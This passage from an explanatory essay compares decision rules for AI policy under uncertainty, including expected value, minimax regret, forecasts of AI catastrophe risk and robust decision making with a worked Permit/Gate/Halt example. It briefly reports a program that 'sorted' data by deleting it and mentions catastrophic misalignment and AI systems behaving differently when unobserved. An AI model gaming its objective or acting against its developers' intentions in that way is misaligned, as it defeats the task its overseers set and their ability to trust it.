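The policy with the smallest maximum regret brings net carbon dioxide emissions to zero in 2050. About 80% of the candidates take longer, and 30% take until after 2100. Under the chosen policy, peak warming averages 2.2°C and stays between 1.8°C and 2.6°C across the 100 structures. Across all combinations of policies and structures, peak warming averages 2.6°C and reaches up to 5°C. Rennels and colleagues also calculated the policy that would maximise expected welfare if all 100 structures were equally likely, and it reaches net zero nearly 30 years later.

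The difference arises because emitting too much carbon causes more regret than emitting too little. Emitting about 500 billion tonnes too much led to an average regret about four times as high as emitting that much too little, and to a maximum regret about 15 times as high. The largest regrets came from structures in which warming permanently slows economic growth. Economists disagree about whether it does, so the result depends on a contested group of extreme states, much as the British electricity decision did. But it doesn't depend only on the single worst case, because when Rennels and colleagues ranked policies by average instead of maximum regret, the chosen policy also reached zero emissions in 2050.

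The study is less vulnerable to menu dependence than the AI example. It measures regret in each structure against the best path allowed by its limits on how fast emissions can be cut. Adding another path within those limits therefore could not raise the regret of the existing ones, though loosening the limits could. Rennels and colleagues acknowledge that they leave out climate tipping points, cover only part of the uncertainty about the cost of cutting emissions, and model policies that never adjust as governments learn more.

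Regret aversion favours fast action in this study because acting too slowly can lead to far larger losses than acting too fast. In the AI example, the largest regret also comes from too little caution, with a value of 900 for Permit. But too much caution can cause regret as well, and Halt's largest regret is twice Gate's. A government that used the climate study as a model for AI would have to estimate the losses from both kinds of mistake before it could tell how strict a policy minimax regret would recommend.

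## Expected value and the dispute over AI risk probabilities

The expected value of a policy is the sum of its outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. In Dominitz and Manski's notation, with *P*(*s*) for the probability of state *s*, the expected value of policy *c* is

*EV*(*c*) = Σ *P*(*s*) × *w*(*c*, *s*),

where Σ means adding up the products for all the states. The rule is to pick the policy with the highest total. A 10% chance of losing 1000 therefore counts the same as a certain loss of 100. Regulators use a version of the method in cost-benefit analysis, where they usually express the outcomes in money.

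### The case for expected value

Expected value includes the losses from too much caution as well as from too little. Unlike maximin, it counts the benefits lost by choosing Halt in the Benign state, weighted by that state's probability. Ministers who disagree about the chance of a catastrophe can therefore make different choices.

The rule also avoids menu dependence, because a policy's expected value does not depend on which other policies are available. Under minimax regret, adding Accelerate, the subsidised rapid release, changed the choice from Gate to Permit. A government maximising expected value might choose Accelerate itself, but adding that option could not change its ranking of Permit and Gate.

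Another argument for the rule is that people who ignore the laws of probability can end up accepting a certain loss. Suppose an official would pay $60 for a ticket that pays $100 if AI causes a catastrophe this century, and another $60 for a ticket that pays $100 if it does not. An official who buys both spends $120 and gets back $100 whatever happens, a guaranteed loss known as a Dutch book. In *Catastrophic Risk, Uncertainty, and Agency Analysis*, a working paper for the Institute for Law & AI, Phillips-Robins (2022) uses this idea to argue that policymakers should assign probabilities even to extreme risks. Critics find it far-fetched that a rational person must take one side of every bet, since anyone can decline a wager on the end of the world. Phillips-Robins replies that a policymaker cannot decline, because doing nothing is also a choice and society bears the consequences.

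Phillips-Robins concludes that deep uncertainty is an incoherent concept in practical policymaking, since every choice implies some probability. This conclusion is too strong, because a choice can be compatible with many different probabilities. Buying travel insurance, for example, shows only that the buyer thinks a mishap is likely enough to justify the premium. The argument also concerns a single decision maker. If two ministers hold conflicting probabilities and each is consistent, it gives no reason to prefer either.

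### The thresholds in the example

To apply the rule to Permit, Gate and Halt, the government needs a probability for each state. Suppose it gives the Harmful state 20%, and let *p* be the probability of the Catastrophic state. The Benign state then has a probability of 0.8 − *p*, and the expected values are:

- Permit: 400(0.8 − *p*) + 50(0.2) − 1000*p* = 330 − 1400*p*
- Gate: 320(0.8 − *p*) + 150(0.2) − 300*p* = 286 − 620*p*
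- Halt: 0(0.8 − *p*) + 0(0.2) − 100*p* = −100*p*

Permit has the highest expected value at *p* = 0, but its value falls fastest as *p* rises. It ties with Gate when 330 − 1400*p* = 286 − 620*p*, which gives *p* = 44/780, or about 5.6%. Gate ties with Halt when 286 − 620*p* = −100*p*, which gives *p* = 286/520, or 55%. Permit is therefore best below about 5.6%, Gate from there to 55%, and Halt above 55%.

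| Policy | *p* = 1% | *p* = 5% | *p* = 10% | *p* = 60% |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Permit | 316 | 260 | 190 | −510 |
| Gate | 280 | 255 | 224 | −86 |
| Halt | −1 | −5 | −10 | −60 |

The thresholds depend on the other numbers too. If Gate's disputed loss in the Catastrophic state were 500 instead of 300, the thresholds would move to 7.6% and about 40%. The probability of the Harmful state has a larger effect on the choice between Permit and Gate. If that probability were 30% instead of 20%, Gate would overtake Permit once *p* reached 3.3%. If it were above about 44%, Gate would be better than Permit even if a catastrophe were impossible, so ordinary fraud and cyberattacks could justify the tests by themselves.

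Published estimates fall on both sides of 5.6%. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports a survey from May and June 2026 on the chance that, by 2100, AI will cause a catastrophe that kills more than 10% of humanity over a five-year period. The median expert put that chance at 2% if AI progress is slow and 10% if it is rapid. In the slow scenario, AI remains a capable assistant. In the rapid one, it can match or surpass the best humans at cognitive and physical tasks by 2030.

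Participants in other exercises were asked about extinction or similar outcomes. Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, report the results of a 2022 tournament in which AI experts and superforecasters (people with unusually good prediction records) spent months trying to persuade each other. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes joint work on the question by 22 people who disagreed about AI. AI Impacts' *FAQ* covers a 2023 survey of AI researchers.

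| Group | Outcome | Estimate | Best policy |
|---|---|---:|---|
| Sceptics in the collaboration | Existential catastrophe by 2100 | 0.12% | Permit |
| Superforecasters in the tournament | Extinction by 2100 | 0.38% | Permit |
| Experts in 2026, slow progress | Over 10% of people killed, by 2100 | 2% | Permit |
| AI experts in the tournament | Extinction by 2100 | 3% | Permit |
| AI researchers in 2023 | Extinction or similar | 5% (10% on one question) | Permit (Gate) |
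| Experts in 2026, rapid progress | Over 10% of people killed, by 2100 | 10% | Gate |
| Concerned experts in the collaboration | Existential catastrophe by 2100 | 20% | Gate |

None of these estimates comes near 55%, so on the example's numbers none supports a ban. The choice between Permit and Gate depends on whom the government believes. It also depends on the period it considers, because the 2026 experts' median for rapid progress is 5% by 2050, just below the threshold.

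In the example, *p* is the probability that AI systems are capable of catastrophic damage, whereas forecasters estimate the probability that the damage will happen, allowing for the precautions they expect. A reader's comment beneath Narayanan and Kapoor's essay illustrates the difference with asteroids. If everyone expects engineers to deflect a dangerous asteroid, the forecast probability of an impact may be close to zero, but the engineers still need to deflect it. A government that used such forecasts as *p* could underestimate the value of its own safeguards.

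### What cost-benefit studies find

Phillips-Robins proposes that US agencies apply cost-benefit analysis to catastrophic risks, and rejects the precautionary principle partly because it gives too little guidance. No measure against pandemics rules out the worst case, and an official advised to take precautions still doesn't know which ones to take or how much to spend. Phillips-Robins adds that officials need probabilities to set the principle's evidence threshold, and might as well use them to compare costs and benefits. But an estimate can be precise enough to apply the threshold and still too rough for that comparison. Officials may know that the chance of a catastrophe is above 0.1% without knowing whether it is 1% or 10%, and in the example those two figures lead to different policies.

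Shulman and Thornley argue in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* that ordinary cost-benefit analysis already justifies much more spending on catastrophic risks. They define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least 5 billion people. They use the philosopher Toby Ord's estimates of the risk over the next hundred years, which are 10% for AI, 3% for engineered pandemics and 5% for nuclear war. From these they calculate a combined risk of at least 17%, or about 1.85% per decade. At that rate, the average American would have about a 1% chance of dying in such a catastrophe within ten years, roughly ten times the chance of dying in a car accident.

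Shulman and Thornley consider a package of measures against all three dangers that would cost the US government less than $400 billion over a decade. They assume it would cut the risk of a global catastrophe by at least 0.1 percentage points, which would save 181,500 American lives on average. US agencies value such savings by estimating what people will pay for small reductions in their own risk of death. At the Department of Transportation's lowest figure of $7 million per life, the benefit is $1.27 trillion. They then assume the whole benefit arrives after ten years and discount it by 7% a year, which leaves $646 billion. With assumptions they regard as more reasonable, the benefits are over 20 times the costs.

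The argument does not rely on the welfare of distant generations. About 80% of the benefit in Shulman and Thornley's calculation goes to Americans who are already alive. Some philosophers argue that extinction would be overwhelmingly bad because it would prevent vast numbers of people from ever living. Shulman and Thornley think democratic governments cannot base policy on this view, because it would demand extreme sacrifices from people alive today.

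The weakest figure is the risk reduction of 0.1 percentage points, which Shulman and Thornley defend as a low bar but don't model in detail. On their cautious assumptions, the package would fail the test if it cut the risk by less than about 0.06 percentage points. Little of the money would go to AI, with up to $10 billion for AI safety and governance compared with more than $120 billion for a network to detect new pathogens in waterways and wastewater. Their result therefore supports research and preparation, but it doesn't show whether governments should restrict the release of AI systems.

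Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, compares the economic benefits of AI directly with the risk of extinction. Jones, an economist at Stanford, begins with a simple model in which AI raises consumption by 10% a year but brings a 1% chance of extinction for each year of use. Society should continue as long as

*δ* × *v* ≤ *g*,

where *δ* is the yearly risk of extinction, *g* is the growth rate and *v* is the value of a year of life divided by a year's consumption. In the United States *v* is about 6, since a year of life is worth around $250,000 and the average person consumes around $40,000. The yearly risk therefore costs the equivalent of 6% of consumption, which is less than the 10% gain. If the risk were 2% a year, the cost would be 12% and society should stop using AI at once.

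Even at an extinction risk of 1% a year, society should eventually stop using AI, because life becomes more valuable as people grow richer. How soon depends on *γ*, which measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value. When *γ* is 1, each doubling of consumption improves welfare by the same amount, and society should use AI for 40 years, accepting a one-in-three chance of extinction in exchange for a 55-fold rise in consumption. When *γ* is 2, no amount of consumption can raise welfare above a fixed ceiling, so society should stop after 4.5 years, with a total risk of 4%.

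Jones also calculates the largest one-off risk of extinction worth accepting for permanent growth of 10% a year instead of 2%. This maximum changes greatly if AI also halves the death rate, which raises life expectancy in the model from 100 to 200 years.

| *γ* | Faster growth only | Faster growth and half the death rate |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 1.01 | 35% | 57.2% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29.0% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% |

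When *γ* is 2 or 3, much faster growth justifies only a small risk of extinction. Even infinite consumption would justify a risk of at most 7.1% when *γ* is 2, or 2.6% when it is 3. Longer lives justify a much larger risk because the value of extra years does not diminish in the way that the value of extra consumption does. An official who put the risk of extinction at 10% and *γ* at 2 should reject AI if it would only make people richer, but accept it if it would also halve the death rate.

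Jones's result shows why the outcomes in a decision table must already reflect how much people value them when the table is used to calculate expected values. In the example, Accelerate has a higher expected value than the other three policies whenever *p* is below about 20%, mainly because of its outcome of 1300 in the Benign state. If that number measured money, and extra money lost value as quickly as it does when *γ* is 2, much of the advantage could disappear.

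In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, Jones (2025) assumes that developers will build advanced AI and asks how much society should spend to make it safer. If *s* is the share of income to spend, then *s*/(1 − *s*) equals the product of the effectiveness of spending, the risk, and the value of a person's remaining life in years of consumption. With 0.01 for effectiveness, 1% for the risk and 180 for the value of life, the product is 1.8%. For most of the cases Jones considers, the model justifies spending at least 1% of national income each year, without counting future generations. The exceptions mostly combine a low risk with ineffective spending. Jones compares this with the Covid-19 pandemic, when Americans gave up about 4% of national income in response to a mortality risk of roughly 0.3%.

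Effectiveness is the hardest of the three factors to estimate. In the simulations, Jones assumes that spending a full year's national income would eliminate anywhere from none to 99% of the risk that spending can reduce. This range reflects how little anyone knows, but it also means that the average result, more than 8% of national income, is of little use for judging any actual safety programme.

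### Fat tails and tiny probabilities

A few extreme outcomes can dominate an expected value. In a normal distribution, such as that of human heights, most values are close to the average and extremes are very rare. Changes in share prices don't follow a normal distribution. Phillips-Robins reports that between 1871 and 2021 the largest monthly rise in the S&P 500, an index of American shares, was 50.3%, and the largest fall was 26.4%. A normal distribution with the same average and spread would have produced a largest rise of only about 16% and a largest fall of about 15%. Distributions in which extreme events are this common have "fat tails".

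Fat tails make the expected loss infinite when the damage grows without limit and as fast as its probability shrinks. Suppose there is a 1-in-100 chance of losing 1000, a 1-in-200 chance of losing 2000, a 1-in-400 chance of losing 4000, and so on without end. Each possibility adds 10 to the expected loss, so the total is infinite.

The economist Martin Weitzman identified a similar problem in climate policy. Phillips-Robins illustrates it with an estimate that implies a 5% chance of more than 5°C of warming if atmospheric carbon dioxide doubles. If the possible temperatures follow a normal distribution, there is little chance of more than about 6°C, but if the distribution has a fat tail, the chance of more than 10°C exceeds 1%. Weitzman's "dismal theorem" holds that, under certain assumptions about uncertainty and people's preferences, the expected loss is infinite, so society should spend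 almost everything it has on prevention.

Phillips-Robins replies that the loss cannot be infinite, because extinction sets a limit and people routinely accept small risks of death for other benefits. But the result then depends on where analysts cap the loss. If every loss in the example's Catastrophic column were ten times as large, the thresholds would fall from 5.6% and 55% to about 0.6% and 12%. If the losses were a hundred times as large, the thresholds would fall to about 0.06% and 1.4%. An official who put *p* at 2% would choose Permit with the original losses, Gate with losses ten times as large and Halt with losses a hundred times as large.

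A related worry, known as fanaticism, is that a tiny chance of an enormous loss can outweigh everything else. The judge and legal scholar Richard Posner discussed the suggestion that particle accelerators had a tiny chance of creating an object that would destroy the Earth. If extinction is bad enough, that suggestion alone might have justified banning accelerators. Narayanan and Kapoor see the same danger in AI policy and compare it to Pascal's wager, the argument that even a slight chance of eternal punishment makes it rational to believe in God.

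Rejecting fanaticism is harder than it first appears. Most people would prefer a 99.999% chance of saving a million lives to the certainty of saving one. They would probably also accept a slightly smaller chance of saving vastly more. If they keep making such trades, they end up with almost no chance of saving anyone. Someone who refuses the last trade has to explain which earlier trade was a mistake.

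Phillips-Robins suggests that more extravagant claims usually deserve less probability, so a policy's expected value might fall as its promised benefit rises. Phillips-Robins also advises agencies to give a convincing argument in words whenever their figures depend on a small chance of an enormous loss. This is sensible advice, though it means that expected value alone no longer decides whether to adopt a policy. Fanaticism is a weaker objection to acting on AI risk if the probability is between 2% and 10%, since people insure against much less likely events. The objection becomes serious if the true probability is one in a million, which critics say nobody can rule out.

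### Whether the probabilities are good enough to use

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a government needs to justify restrictions on freedom to the people it restricts, and that current estimates of existential risk from AI cannot provide that justification. They do not claim that it is meaningless to give a unique event a probability.

Narayanan and Kapoor see no adequate reference class (a set of comparable past cases) for human extinction caused by AI. Animal extinctions and the industrial revolution, for example, are no guide to whether people will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

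Scientists can sometimes rely on a model instead. Astronomers have never observed an asteroid strike large enough to threaten civilisation, but they can extrapolate from records of thousands of small impacts. They can also use data from nuclear tests to estimate how large an impact would have to be to darken the skies and ruin agriculture. Narayanan and Kapoor say that no comparable model exists for AI, because the unknowns concern technological progress and governance.

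Forecasters then have to rely on their own judgement, and their estimates differ widely. In the 2022 tournament, a quarter of the AI experts put the risk of extinction at 12% or more, while a quarter of the superforecasters put it close to zero. Narayanan and Kapoor read the participants' reasons and found mostly speculation of the kind anyone might offer.

Narayanan and Kapoor use a thought experiment to show why good records, which people often accept in place of an explanation, do not justify trusting forecasters about rare events. One forecaster knows the true probability of every event. Another is identical but never gives a figure below 1%, and so greatly exaggerates one-in-a-million risks. To be confident of telling them apart would take about a hundred million forecasts under one common scoring method and about a trillion under another.

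Some critics suspect that estimates of AI risk are too high. People who think AI will change the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and people worried about extinction may be more likely to take up forecasting. Some scoring methods also impose an infinite penalty on anyone who gives zero probability to something that then happens, so an unsure forecaster has a reason to choose a higher number. These explanations are plausible, but they do not show how large the bias is.

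In a later essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor add that the consequences of each policy are as uncertain as the probabilities, and that restrictions on AI might even make a catastrophe more likely. They also distinguish uncertainty that more observation can resolve from uncertainty that it probably can't. In early 2025, astronomers gave the asteroid YR4 about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032. That figure reflected imprecise measurements, and further observations resolved the uncertainty. A 10% chance of nuclear war mostly reflects events that have not happened yet, so more observation is unlikely to settle it. Narayanan and Kapoor put catastrophic misalignment, in which an AI system causes disaster by acting against its developer's or user's intentions, in the same category as YR4, since research might show that the true risk is zero.

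Tokson, who defends a maximin approach to AI, replies that experts have a basis for their estimates, because most extinction scenarios have several components and each has precedents. To estimate whether AI will surpass human abilities in general, experts can look at the areas where it already does, such as chess and Go. To estimate the chance that such a system would act against human interests, they can look at cases like the program that was trained to sort data quickly and found that the fastest method was to delete it. To estimate what might happen next, they can look at less capable species, whose extinction rate has risen to between 100 and 1,000 times its historical level since humans came to dominate the planet. They can then multiply the probabilities of the components to get an estimate for the whole scenario.

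This answers part of the objection. If animal extinctions serve only as evidence for the last step, they don't need to show whether anyone will build superintelligent AI. Ord's 10% estimate has a similar structure. It is the product of a 50% chance that human-level AI is developed by 2120 and a 20% chance that such AI would lead to an existential catastrophe. Breaking an estimate into parts also helps people see where they disagree.

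However, multiplying the probabilities also multiplies their errors. If the probability of each of three components is between 10% and 50%, their product could be anywhere from 0.1% to 12.5%. The probability of each later step is also conditional on the earlier steps having happened. Precedents are weakest for these conditional probabilities, because no species has designed, trained and tested its own rival. Tokson gives good reasons to take the risk seriously, but precedents like these cannot show whether *p* is above or below 5.6%.

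Narayanan and Kapoor hold that the state should not restrict freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. Tokson points out that this principle, taken seriously, would invalidate a large share of existing laws. Narayanan and Kapoor also say that restricting AI development is likely to increase existential risk. A reader objected in a comment that if forecasts of that risk are so unreliable, nobody can say this with confidence either. The objection is fair, because judging whether a policy raises or lowers a probability also requires a forecast without a good reference class.

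### What the forecasting record shows

Some forecasters defend assigning probabilities to AI risk on grounds of accountability. *A case for nuanced risk assessment*, by a product manager at the forecasting platform Metaculus, argues that numerical forecasts let others track who predicts AI progress accurately. Enough forecasts have now come due to begin this tracking.

Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared 18 months of forecasts with what happened. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress the most. AI experts underestimated it by less, and the leaders of AI companies slightly overestimated it. Todd's own March 2025 article had argued that there was a significant chance of artificial general intelligence by 2030. Many people accused Todd of believing company leaders' hype, but the article's figures for what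 AI would be able to do by the end of 2026 proved too low.

Superforecasters had already been wrong about an earlier milestone. Those in the 2022 tournament gave AI only a 2.3% chance of achieving a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, while domain experts gave it 8.6% (Forecasting Research Institute, 2025). AI achieved that score in July 2025.

Some forecasts predicted faster AI progress than occurred. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) checked their own scenario of very rapid development and found that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the predicted pace. A later update raised the figure to about 75%.

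Narayanan and Kapoor advised anyone who used the tournament's estimates at all to prefer the superforecasters' figures to the AI experts', because past research had found that trained forecasters outperform specialists. This advice is less convincing because the specialists have recently forecast AI progress more accurately.

The specialists could be right about AI's abilities and still be wrong about catastrophe. A forecaster can often predict a test score by extending a trend, and will know within months whether the prediction was correct. The probability of a catastrophe also depends on what AI systems do when nobody is checking, how criminals use them and how well society defends itself. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2026 survey, participants disagreed about whether smaller disasters would prompt governments to act before a larger one occurred. Skill at predicting mathematics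 scores is little help with that question. Forecasters who underestimate AI's abilities also may not be underestimating its dangers, since more capable systems may be better at finding security flaws before attackers do.

The record does bear indirectly on *p*. The experts in the survey put the risk by 2100 at 2% with slow progress and 10% with rapid progress. If those were the only possibilities, and *q* were the probability of rapid progress, the overall risk would be 2% + 8% × *q*, which passes 5.6% when *q* reaches about 45%. A government that had expected slow progress might therefore have reason to move from Permit to Gate after seeing how badly such forecasts had done. The calculation is rough, because progress could fall between the two scenarios, and it assumes the 2% and 10% are correct. Capability forecasts can help a government judge which scenario it is in, but not how dangerous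 that scenario is.

### Imprecise probabilities

A government that can't defend a single probability may still be able to defend a range, which decision theorists call an imprecise probability. Using a range is a middle position between Phillips-Robins's view that officials should always produce a number and Narayanan and Kapoor's view that the numbers are unfit for policy.

With a range, the government compares the policies at every value of *p* it considers reasonable. If one policy is best throughout, the imprecision doesn't matter. For example, Permit has the highest expected value at every *p* between 1% and 5%, and Gate has the highest at every *p* between 10% and 40%.

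If the range of probability estimates includes 5.6%, expected value alone can't rank Permit and Gate. In the Forecasting Research Institute's collaboration, the sceptics estimated 0.12% and the concerned experts 20%. Permit's expected value is 43 higher than Gate's at 0.12% and 112 lower at 20%. Gate has a higher expected value than Halt over the whole range, so the government can still reject a ban without deciding which group is right.

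Imprecise probabilities also weaken the Dutch book argument. Someone who thinks that *p* is between 1% and 20% might buy a ticket that pays $100 in a catastrophe if it costs less than $1, sell one for more than $20, and refuse to trade at prices in between. Nobody can use those prices to guarantee that this person loses money. However, a government choosing between Permit and Gate can't refuse to trade, because failing to decide leaves Permit in place, so it needs a further rule for choosing between them.

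The government could apply maximin to the expected values. Over the range from 0.12% to 20%, Permit's lowest expected value is 50 and Gate's is 162, so the government would choose Gate. It could instead apply minimax regret. Permit can fall short of the best policy by up to 112 and Gate by up to 43, so the government would again choose Gate.

Both rules still amount to choosing a single probability. Permit and Gate have their lowest expected values at the top of the range, so the first rule gives the same answer as assuming that *p* is 20%. The regret calculation gives the same answer as using the middle of the range, about 10%. Critics can therefore argue that the ends of the range are as poorly grounded as the single estimates they replaced.

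The ends of the range may still be easier to defend than a single estimate. To reject Halt in favour of Gate, the government has to show only that *p* is below 55%, as it is in every estimate in the table. To reject Permit under the more cautious rule, it has to show that a value above 5.6% is reasonable, not that it is correct. People can still dispute whether 10% or 20% is reasonable, but calling 10% reasonable is a much weaker claim than saying that the probability of catastrophe is 10%.

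## Robust decision making: testing policies against many futures

Robert Lempert and colleagues developed robust decision making (RDM) at RAND, an American policy research organisation, to compare policies when forecasts are unreliable or disputed. Analysts run a computer model hundreds or thousands of times under different assumptions to see where each policy fails. A government can use a range of probabilities to test its choice against disagreement about how likely a catastrophe is, and RDM allows it to vary other disputed assumptions at the same time, such as how well safeguards work. *Supporting Climate-Related Decisions Under Uncertainty* (Lempert, 2025) describes the purpose as making better decisions rather than better predictions.

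Robust decision making grew out of an argument at RAND in the 1980s about computer simulations of war. In 1982 a British task force set out on a two-month voyage to the Falkland Islands, and sceptics challenged RAND's modellers to use the time to predict the course of the fighting. The modellers declined, saying that their simulations provided insight, not predictions. The sceptics wondered what that insight was worth if nobody trusted the model to predict. The method's developers later answered that even a model that cannot predict the future can be used to find which assumptions a plan depends on.

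### The steps of an RDM analysis

In many policy studies, analysts settle on a forecast and then look for the best policy given that forecast. Lempert, Popper and colleagues (2013), in *Making Good Decisions Without Predictions*, describe RDM as running this analysis backward. Analysts start with a proposed policy and ask what would have to be true for it to fail. They work through five steps, and often go back to an earlier one when the results raise new questions:

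1. Frame the decision. Officials, affected groups and analysts agree on the goals, the available policies, the uncertainties and the models that connect policies to outcomes. They also decide what counts as failure.
2. Simulate many futures. A future is one complete set of assumptions, and the analysts run every policy in each one.
3. Find the conditions in which each policy fails. This step is called scenario discovery.
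4. Compare the trade-offs, such as a higher cost now against fewer failures later.
5. Revise the policies to deal with their weaknesses, and test them again.

There are usually too many possible futures to run them all, so analysts choose a varied sample. In an early RDM study comparing carbon taxes with subsidies for clean technology, Robalino and Lempert used a search algorithm to select 1,611 futures to represent a much larger set (described in Mogensen and Thorstad, *Tough enough?*, 2020).

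In scenario discovery, an algorithm searches the results for a short description of the futures in which a policy fails. *Scenario Discovery for Urban Planning* (2025) defines these vulnerable cases as combinations of uncertain inputs that lead to outcomes below the required standard. A good description has high coverage (it includes most of the failures) and high density (most of the futures it includes are failures). Describing a water plan's failures as "futures with some rain" would have full coverage but low density. Analysts also prefer descriptions with few conditions, because officials have to understand and remember them.

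Lempert and colleagues' account of a debate in the US Congress shows how useful such a description can be. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, Congress promised to cover part of insurers' losses from very large terrorist attacks. In 2007, when Congress was considering whether to renew the guarantee, members wanted to know if it would cost taxpayers money. RAND tested thousands of combinations of 17 uncertain factors and found that the two that mattered most were the chance of an attack that caused more than $40 billion in losses and the share of uninsured losses that a future Congress would choose to compensate.

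The Treasury and the Congressional Budget Office had assumed that Congress would pay the uninsured nothing, and concluded that the guarantee would be costly. RAND found that assuming almost any other level of compensation would have changed that conclusion. Congress renewed the guarantee. It saved money over a wide range of possibilities, so members did not have to predict exactly what their successors would do.

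### A water plan tested in 200 futures

The Inland Empire Utilities Agency supplies water to a part of Southern California where cities have been replacing farmland. Its 2005 plan relied on raising groundwater use by 75% and recycled water use by 600%, and did not account for climate change. In 2007 RAND helped the agency test the plan. Lempert and colleagues report that the analysts built a computer model of the water system and ran the plan to 2030 in 200 futures. The futures differed in the climate, the agency's success in meeting its recycling and groundwater goals, the price of imported water and the use of water-saving technology.

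The agency counted the plan as a failure if its total cost, including the cost of shortages, was at least 20% above the original best estimate. The plan failed in about 120 of the 200 futures. The analysts had varied six factors, but the failures came from a combination of three: rainfall dropped by at least 10%, the amount of rain soaking into the region's aquifers dropped by at least 3%, and climate change affected imported supplies more than expected. If any one of these did not happen, the plan did reasonably well.

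The agency then compared several alternatives. One kept the near-term investments of the 2005 plan, but had managers check every five years whether the gap between projected supply and demand exceeded a set limit, and respond if it did. This change alone cut the number of failures to about 30. Making every improvement under consideration immediately would have removed almost all the failures, but would have been much harder to carry out. The agency chose to add the five-yearly checks, expand recycling and store more surplus water for dry years. This plan failed in 25 futures. Even some residents who doubted climate change supported it.

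The drop from 120 failures to 25 occurred in a model, so it does not prove that the region will have a better water supply. The analysis did show the agency that it could postpone many expensive decisions, as long as it kept checking whether they had become necessary.

### Signposts and triggers

An adaptive plan changes in response to new information. It consists of actions to take now, signposts to monitor, triggers, and responses prepared in advance. A signpost is a trend or event that bears on whether the plan will succeed, such as the gap between water supply and demand. A trigger is the value of a signpost at which the decision maker takes the next step. Planners may also take shaping actions, which make a dangerous future less likely, and hedging actions, which limit the damage if it arrives.

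Setting a trigger involves a trade-off between acting too early and acting too late. Analysts who simulated plans for the Colorado River in 23,508 futures found that early triggers reduced failures but widened the range of possible costs. Late triggers avoided some unnecessary projects but left the region less protected in dry futures.

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a RAND report (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), suggests two triggers for reassessing plans that assume slow AI progress. One is an AI system completing software projects that take several weeks without human help, and the other is AI substantially automating more than half of AI research. It also suggests choosing signposts to suit each policy. Officials would tighten security measures in response to what systems can do, even before companies release them, but could adjust employment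 policy in response to changes in jobs and wages.

The same report warns against "trip wires" that automatically trigger a fixed response. AI systems have already passed professional examinations and reached other milestones that once seemed remarkable, and none led to a dramatic change in policy. Officials find it hard to choose the right threshold in advance, and people dispute its importance when a system crosses it. Sarma and colleagues would therefore use indicators to guide regular reassessment. This avoids committing a government to a badly chosen rule, but it also makes delay easy. A government could reduce that danger by deciding beforehand who must reassess the policy, and by what date.

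Adaptive plans also depend on having enough time to respond. *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* (2025) recommends that policymakers have the resources to act early and expand their response as conditions change. A water agency may have years between noticing a shortage and running out of water, but a government has no comparable time to respond once a developer has published a dangerous model's parameters. An adaptive AI policy therefore needs signposts that give warning before release.

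### Permit, Gate and Halt in 24 futures

A small version of the method needs only arithmetic. The expected-value calculation assumed the government knew that Gate's outcome in the Catastrophic state was −300. Suppose the government is now uncertain about that outcome and about *p*, the probability of the Catastrophic state. It considers six values of *p* from 0 to 0.5 and four outcomes for Gate: −100, −300, −600 and −1000. At −100 the safeguards protect the country as well as a ban would, and at −1000 they give no more protection than Permit. Pairing each probability with each outcome produces 24 futures.

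The probability of the Harmful state stays at 20%. If *L* is the size of Gate's loss in the Catastrophic state, Gate's expected value is 286 − (320 + *L*)*p*. The expected values of Permit and Halt do not depend on *L*.

| Policy | *p* = 0 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Permit | 330 | 190 | 50 | −90 | −230 | −370 |
| Gate, if its outcome is −100 | 286 | 244 | 202 | 160 | 118 | 76 |
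| Gate, if its outcome is −300 | 286 | 224 | 162 | 100 | 38 | −24 |
| Gate, if its outcome is −600 | 286 | 194 | 102 | 10 | −82 | −174 |
| Gate, if its outcome is −1000 | 286 | 154 | 22 | −110 | −242 | −374 |
| Halt | 0 | −10 | −20 | −30 | −40 | −50 |

Suppose the government requires an expected outcome of at least 100. Permit passes in 8 futures, because it meets the requirement at two values of *p* regardless of Gate's outcome. Gate passes in 14 futures and Halt in none.

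Gate's 10 failures occur where a catastrophe is likely and safeguards are weak. Gate fails once *p* reaches 0.5 if the safeguards limit the loss to 100, and once *p* reaches 0.2 if they do nothing. A good short description of the failures is "*p* is at least 0.3 and the loss is at least 300". Gate fails in eight of the nine futures that fit this description, so the density is 89%. The description leaves out two of the 10 failures, so the coverage is 80%.

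This description also suggests how to improve the policy. The government cannot choose *p*, but it can pay for better tests and safeguards. If it could guarantee a loss of no more than 100, Gate would pass at five of the six probabilities. With safeguards this strong, more research into *p* would be less useful, unless *p* might be close to 0.5.

Gate's success also depends on the requirement, as the number of futures in which each policy passes shows.

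| Required expected outcome | Permit | Gate | Halt |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| At least 300 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| At least 100 | 8 | 14 | 0 |
| At least −60 | 12 | 19 | 24 |

Each of the three policies is the most robust under one of these requirements. A government that insists on large benefits will favour Permit, and one that only wants to avoid a substantial expected loss will favour Halt. The choice of requirement depends on what people value, so a government cannot settle it by simulation. Gate has some claim to be robust even to this choice, since it comes first or ties for first at every requirement from −30 to 286.

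The government could also consider an adaptive plan that starts with Gate and switches to Halt if a catastrophe turns out to be likely and the safeguards turn out to be weak. With a requirement of −60, this plan would pass in all 24 futures, as long as officials recognised the five in which Gate fails and switched in time. With a requirement of 100, the option to switch would not help, because Halt never reaches 100.

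Ministers can compare the trade-offs by asking what they would have to believe to prefer Halt to Gate. They would need to believe that *p* is above 55% if Gate's loss is 300, above about 35% if it is 600, and above about 23% if it is 1000. A minister who supports a ban and thinks *p* is 30% must therefore also think that safeguards are very weak. Supporters of Halt and Gate can then argue about how strong the safeguards are, which they may be able to test.

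### Robust satisficing as a rule of choice

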